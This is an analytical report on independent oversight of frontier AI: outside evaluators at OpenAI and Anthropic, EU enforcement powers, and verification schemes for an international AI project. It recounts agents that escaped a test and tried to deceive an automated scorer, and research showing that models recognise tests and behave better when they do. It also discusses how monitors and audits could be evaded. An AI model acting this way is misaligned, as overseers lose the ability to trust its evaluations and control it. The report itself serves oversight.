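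There was also far too much for the investigators to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse most of it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that same model. They found no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, later wrote that the analysis was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

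OpenAI could not stop the investigators from describing the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private report. The published version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Other reviewers should include a similar statement so that readers know whether the deletions matter.

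METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting. METR had made similar compromises in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It let companies drop out without any announcement and sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by both reports. Its candour is welcome, but readers cannot know what a reviewer with a guaranteed right of access would have added.

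### Evaluators embedded in the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessments.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

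METR's arrangement, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic is also creating two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

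OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator Zvi sets out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
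| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved in substantive talks with others | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | Redactions for confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about internal-only models |

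METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects are useful, but they give evaluators far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,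 and that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff.

Under a compromise in its terms, Apollo may publish what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee's warning may therefore stay secret, even though the public knows that something is missing.

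Employees may also hesitate to speak at all. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, but either one gives remaining staff a reason to be cautious. Private interviews with protection from retaliation would help more than a longer list of approved names.

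METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough time find things a company has missed.

### Why developers limit access

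Developers mainly fear theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model, and every evaluator's office is another place to steal them from. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The second fear is misuse or accident, especially with safeguards off. OpenAI reported that a configuration error let models reach the internet during hacking exercises that were meant to be cut off from it. The exercises were run by Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with stricter requirements, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

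Evaluators can meet much of the first concern by working on the developer's premises and computers, as METR does, so that the weights never leave. But the developer may then be able to watch what they examine, as the CIA did with the Senate's investigators. Accidents depend on how well a test site is built. Keeping outside evaluators out would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping a test, because OpenAI ran that test itself.

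Trade secrets are harder to handle. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. In the August investigation, OpenAI removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. Readers might want those details to understand why the model misbehaved, but a competitor could also benefit from them. The reasonable answer is to let the evaluator see them under a duty of confidentiality and publish a conclusion that leaves them out.

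METR wants developers to accept private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. When Anthropic planned changes to a risk report that METR had already reviewed, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This let readers see what the company had changed after criticism.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay for the audit. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can refuse fees, but smaller evaluators may not be able to.

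### When a clean result misleads

A developer that chooses which version of a model to submit can, even by accident, get a clean result for one it never releases. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which METR's parent organisation said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the risks reliably. A report should therefore identify the version tested, and the evaluator should repeat some tests on the released version.

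OpenAI explains that a model's performance can also depend on its "harness", the software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task. An evaluator who has only a poor harness may underestimate the model.

Short deadlines cause simpler errors. During their first two visits to OpenAI, METR's investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had helped direct hundreds of others. If they had left after the planned two days, they would have misunderstood what one of the main agents involved was.

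The most difficult problem is that models may recognise a test and behave unusually well, even when the evaluator does everything right. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test and real-use transcripts and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

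Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and Anthropic found some evidence that it sometimes does. Its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that suppressing internal signals associated with recognising tests made the model misbehave somewhat more in some cases. An evaluator who could only query the model could not have run that experiment.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents knew that they were being scored, and many looked for ways to deceive an automated examiner that they believed would read their records, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer and not a human, but their conduct clearly depended on what they thought someone would examine.

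Evaluators should compare test results with records of a model's ordinary work, when there are fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI does this by treating "strong tests do not provoke subversion" and "models have not attempted it during internal use" as separate claims. If models attempted subversion during internal use but not in strong tests, the tests were misleading.

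### What the law can compel

All this access depends on the developers' consent. After the August investigation, a commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigators when an incident is serious enough. The EU has had part of this power since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission, through its AI Office, became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

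The Commission used the power that month to demand information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. It has not named the recipients of either set. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, since the 29th was a Saturday.

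The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but developers cannot treat them like METR's proposals. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require documents, and a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined. If the information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can demand access through the developer's software interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

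The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have none of these powers.

A request for information, however, is a preliminary step and does not mean that a company has broken the law. It also gives officials the company's own account of itself. METR's staff at Anthropic can overhear a concern at lunch that officials would not have known to ask about. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel that could supply some such leads, and officials can follow them up with demands that the company must answer.

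## Deciding what each overseer of an international AI project may see

Governments setting up a joint AI project could specify in the founding treaty what each overseer may see, before the project has any secrets to protect.

No international project to build frontier AI (the most advanced models) exists. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues for one among countries that cannot afford to build such models alone, but acknowledges that it would have no direct precedent. CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the French company Mistral announced a joint model in October 2026, but it will analyse particle collisions, according to Marchandon's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model for physics*. Any rules about what each overseer may see are therefore untested.

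### What the proposals say about secrecy

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest secrecy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Their consortium would be the only organisation allowed to develop such systems, at a guarded site cut off from the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing classified information. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Many states could join, but few would take part in the most advanced work. The paper mentions that an auditing mechanism could complement the consortium, but does not specify what the auditors would see.

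The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, is poor evidence that big secrets can be kept, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as such. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the project passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* sets out a European plan in which secrecy is the exception. Sensitive programmes would run in-house in an upper security tier, while outside partners could join less sensitive ones. A programme that hid information without a clear security reason could be shut down. Member states' representatives would sit on the governing board and receive quarterly reports, and an expert board would publish parts of its internal audits. However, the governing board would have no formal external oversight.

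Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group describes as work in progress, bases its proposed project on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Each of the nine suggested founding members would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Each founding member's leaders would also have a switch to shut down the data centres.

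Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and overseers' access is not on the list of major decisions that need two-thirds. The United States could therefore decide alone what overseers see, unless the treaty settled the matter. The access rules belong in the treaty, because amending it would take two-thirds of the votes. They should also cover contractors, because Forethought wants private companies to build the models.

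*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a joint project could pause if any participating country had serious concerns about its next phase. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and governance, and could halt development. A country or an institute can object only to what it knows about, so these powers would be of little use without access to information about the work.

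Some people would prefer no joint project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that companies with shareholders in many countries would be more practical, especially if AGI arrives soon.

### Model weights

The American research organisation RAND (2024) points out that a thief who copied a model's weights would also need computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to run the model, but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

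Technical inspectors need access to the weights to run the deeper tests and to confirm which version they are testing, but they do not need their own copy. Legislators and the public do not need any access to the weights.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights and defined five security levels, each of which includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | A measure that would affect overseers |
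|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The project controls and records access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, and the project monitors copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | People work with weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and nobody may bring a device near the weights |
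| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Detailed standards are still in development |

An inspector who works with the weights is an insider, and SL2 does not protect against insiders. A project should therefore reach at least SL3 before it lets inspectors use the weights. Until then, its own staff would pose the same risk. An international project that powerful states wanted to steal from would need SL5.

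That level is still a long way off. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to write a standard for the top level, and a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national American effort to reach SL5.

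Inspectors could test and fine-tune the model on the project's computers, through software that returns answers and measurements but never the weights. The limit on outgoing data at RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) would help protect the weights, because they take up far more space than an inspector's findings. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take about 116 days to copy, while a one-megabyte inspection report would take ten seconds.

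Forethought's split encryption would protect stored copies of the weights, since any four of the nine founding members could prevent decryption. But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the model, even if only inside the chips, and whoever controls the data centre could try to take them then.

Some plans for sharing the project's benefits would spread the weights much more widely than inspections would. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the project license models to qualified companies, weights included, when they are too risky for open release, and keep only the most dangerous ones in-house. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses sending weights to licensed organisations in each member country, but calls secure transfer extremely challenging. A government that accepts either arrangement cannot reasonably object to an inspector who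 never receives a copy of the weights.

Training methods are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and a limit on outgoing data cannot prevent that. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so they may have no patent to stop a rival from using a leaked method. Inspectors should see training methods only when a particular question requires it, such as whether someone has trained the model to be loyal to a single country or person, which Forethought's draft treaty aims to prevent.

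### Is the tested model the one in use?

An evaluation is useless if the project tests one model and runs another. Inspectors can check that the two are the same by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the model files, without taking the weights away.

The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits. Changing even one weight gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. Nor can anyone reconstruct the weights from it, so the project could publish the fingerprint. A check would work like this:

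1. Before the evaluation, an inspector calculates the fingerprint of the weight files and records it.
2. The evaluators test that copy and include the fingerprint in their report.
3. Weeks later, the inspector arrives at the data centre unannounced, chooses several servers at random and calculates the fingerprint of the weights they are using.
4. If the two fingerprints match, those servers hold the model that the evaluators tested.

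Checking a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second would take about half an hour. The inspector must calculate the fingerprint, because a dishonest project could otherwise copy the old one from the evaluators' report.

Even a genuine match does not show that the model is safe or that the evaluators tested it well. The fingerprint covers only the weights, so the project could switch off the filters that block dangerous answers without changing it. Inspectors should therefore also fingerprint the filters, standing instructions and tool settings. A match on ten servers cannot rule out a different model on an eleventh, or in an undeclared building.

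A mismatch does not prove cheating either. Engineers often compress weights to make a model run faster, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. After a mismatch, the inspector should ask for an explanation and have the evaluators repeat some of the tests on the compressed version.

Members may suspect that whoever wrote the fingerprinting program hid in it a way to cheat or to steal the weights. To reduce this risk, they could develop the program together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a treaty on nuclear tests. The two countries were still competing to build weapons, but both would benefit from a measuring method they could trust.

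### Evaluation results

A full record of dangerous-capability tests can be nearly as harmful as the model, because it contains the model's most dangerous answers. It might include working instructions for a weapon, or the prompts that got past the safeguards. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train its next model on them and make later results meaningless.

Even a one-line result can reveal sensitive information. If the project announced that its model could design a new biological weapon, other states would learn that such a model was possible and that its weights were worth stealing.

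Overseers still need the results of safety tests. Under Forethought's plan, member governments would vote on when to deploy a model, and they cannot vote sensibly without knowing whether it passed. Legislators need to find out whether the project followed its own rules after a bad result.

For both groups, the least revealing report that is still useful compares the test result with a limit the project set before the test. It might state that a model exceeded the limit for help with biological weapons on 3 March, that the evaluators had high confidence in the result, and that the project stopped training on 4 March. A legislator could judge the project's conduct from that without learning any dangerous biology. The report should also give the model's fingerprint and describe the access the evaluators had.

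The project could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full secret report on the day the evaluators finish it. If the report became public ten years later, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had rewritten it. The evaluators should add a long random code to the file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that the report said only "pass" or "fail" could fingerprint both words and see which one matched.

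The Centre for Future Generations wants safety assessments published and models' capabilities disclosed, even while the models are still in training. This is a good rule for the less sensitive tier. In the upper tier, the project might need a few months to fix a weakness before describing it, but it should not be able to delay publication indefinitely by leaving the weakness unfixed.

### Compute logs

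Compute logs record which chips ran which jobs, when and for how long. A rival could use them to estimate the size and date of the project's next model and to see which lines of research were getting the most resources. A saboteur could find out from them when an attack on a data centre would do the most damage.

Inspectors need the logs to find undeclared training runs and to see who is using finished models. A check on training runs alone would miss a member government that secretly used a finished model to hack a neighbour or track its political opponents, because neither would require any training. For most other overseers, the least revealing form of the logs is a monthly total for each type of work and each government or agency using the models, plus the amount of computing the project cannot explain. The inspectors should check the individual records behind those totals.

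Keeping such records should not be a great burden. Hausenloy and colleagues say that cloud computing companies already track the size of training runs for routine business purposes.

To see how the totals could expose a hidden run, suppose that the project has 100,000 chips, each of which performs an average of 4×10^14 operations a second. Thirty days have 2,592,000 seconds, so the month's capacity is:

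100,000 × 4×10^14 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04×10^26 operations

If the project's declared runs add up to 8×10^25 operations, about 2.4×10^25 are unexplained. That is roughly enough to secretly train a model like GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1×10^25 operations. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a model trained the same way would be far behind today's best. But someone could also use the missing capacity to modify a finished frontier model, which takes much less computing than training one.

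Whether the gap breaks a rule depends on where the treaty sets its limit. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 operations for training outside their proposed consortium, and the gap is 24 times that. Forethought's proposal would require members to get permission for their own runs only above 10^27 operations, and the gap is 2.4% of that.

The gap may also have an innocent cause. It would disappear if the chips had averaged about 3.1×10^14 operations a second, or if they had stood idle for 23% of the month because of repairs and failed jobs. If they had averaged 5×10^14, the gap would roughly double, to about 5×10^25. Inspectors therefore need to measure how heavily the chips were used. Electricity meters can help, since a busy chip uses much more power than an idle one.

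This calculation could not reveal chips that the project never declared, because they would be missing from both the capacity and the declared total. Europol's undeclared network shows that somebody has to look for equipment as well as check the accounts.

### Random checks, and the job nobody logged

Inspectors cannot investigate every entry in a log of millions of jobs, but they can check a random sample against other records. If 5% of entries are false, 59 checks have slightly more than a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, however long the log is. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on a true entry, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%.

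This result depends on generous assumptions. The inspectors must choose entries at random after the project has handed over a log it can no longer change, and they must recognise every false entry they check. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding one falls to about 78%. Even if they recognise them all, they need 299 checks to be 95% sure of finding one when only 1% of entries are false. If there is a single false entry among 10,000, 59 checks have only a 0.6% chance of finding it.

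Inspectors who sample jobs from the log cannot find one that the project left out, however many they check. Someone hiding a training run would therefore do better to omit it than to describe it falsely.

Inspectors can avoid this problem by sampling the chips instead. They would pick a random chip and a random hour, use the power readings to find out whether the chip was busy, and if so, look for a matching job in the log. If unlogged jobs took up 23% of the chips' time, as in the example above, 12 checks would have about a 95% chance of finding one. METR and Redwood Research's check of agents' messages at OpenAI worked similarly. Sampling chips requires a complete list of chips and power readings that the project cannot edit, so the inspectors should install the meters themselves.

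### An access table for four audiences

The table proposes access rules for an upper-tier project. The delays are starting points for negotiation.

| Audience | Content | Form | Delay | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether each model met its safety limits; total computing and the unexplained share; fingerprints of models in use | Published report that marks every deletion | 30 days after an evaluation; three months for computing totals | Two-thirds of member states, for up to six months, while the inspectors announce that something is missing |
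| Member governments | Test conclusions, failures and serious incidents; computing by type of work and by user | The same classified report for every member | 3 days for an incident; 7 days for test results, and always before a vote on deployment | Nobody may refuse conclusions; the inspectors may remove dangerous technical details |
| Cleared legislators | The governments' report, plus a list of refusals and the inspectors' complaints | Secure room with cleared staff, and closed hearings with the inspectors | 14 days; 3 days for an incident | An independent panel, in writing, for named passages only |
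| Resident technical inspectors | All logs and test records; use of the model with its safeguards off; training methods when a question requires them | The project's premises and computers, with no copies of weights | None | The head of security may postpone a session for 24 hours, in writing, because of a specific threat |

All member governments should get the same report because a project that writes a separate version for each can tell them different things. If the treaty allows legislators from different countries to talk to each other, identical reports also let them discuss whether each government acted on a warning that all of the governments received.

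Legislators should hear from the inspectors directly. If everything reached them through their own government, a minister who had misused the model could remove the evidence first. The list of refusals also matters, because legislators can ask about a gap only if they know it exists.

Inspectors have the widest access, so they also need a duty to report. If they find an undeclared run or an unauthorised user, they should tell all member governments and the cleared legislators at the same time, within three days. The project's director should not be able to edit the warning.

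A member state might supply secret data for an evaluation and then claim control over the result. The treaty should require member states to consent to oversight in advance, because a supplier could otherwise veto any of the access set out in the table.

### Theft by overseers or misuse by controllers

The case against wide access is that every overseer is another person whom a foreign intelligence service can bribe, threaten or plant. RAND lists bribery, extortion and the placement of candidates among the ways to steal model weights, and recommends authorising fewer people to access them. Forethought acknowledges that an international project involves more actors than a national one and may therefore be harder to secure. One theft could undo the project, because nobody can take back a copy of the weights.

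This argument is stronger when fewer people already have access to the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. If 1,000 employees can read the compute logs, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 63%, and adding 20 inspectors raises it only to 64%. But if 20 employees can copy the weights, giving another 20 people access almost doubles the chance, from 2% to nearly 4%. The argument is therefore much stronger for weights than for logs, which is why nobody in the table gets a copy of the weights.

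The choice of inspectors matters more than their number. If a rival state nominated one inspector with a 20% chance of leaking the logs, the risk of a leak in the first case would rise from 63% to 71%. Member states should be able to object to a nominee, but no state should choose the inspectors who examine its own use of the model.

The argument for access is that the people who control the project would have an extremely powerful technology and could legally hide what they did with it. Forethought worries that the United States might seize the data centres after the project had built AGI, and proposes the shutdown switches and split encryption partly to prevent this. But a government won't shut down a project that has cost it billions unless it knows that something is wrong, and without independent inspectors it might find out only after the seizure.

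Member governments cannot be relied on to expose every abuse either. They may check each other when their interests conflict, but they might all want to use the model to watch their own citizens. No government would then have a reason to object, though legislators from opposition parties would. Forethought's plan and the Centre for Future Generations' plan are both weakest on this point, because they would leave ultimate control with member countries.

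Supporters of secrecy can reply that a stolen model might kill people, whereas an abuse of power can sometimes be corrected later. This is a serious argument for keeping the weights and dangerous test answers from almost everyone, but a much weaker one for hiding monthly computing totals, the date of a failed test or the name of the agency that used a model, none of which would let a thief run the model. An abuse of power may also be very hard to correct if the people responsible control the most capable AI in the world.

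The two dangers also require different timing. A project below SL3 should keep inspectors away from the weights until its security improves, but it can give them the logs and test records from the first day. If it doesn't admit inspectors until it has a powerful model, the people with the most to hide will negotiate the terms of inspection.
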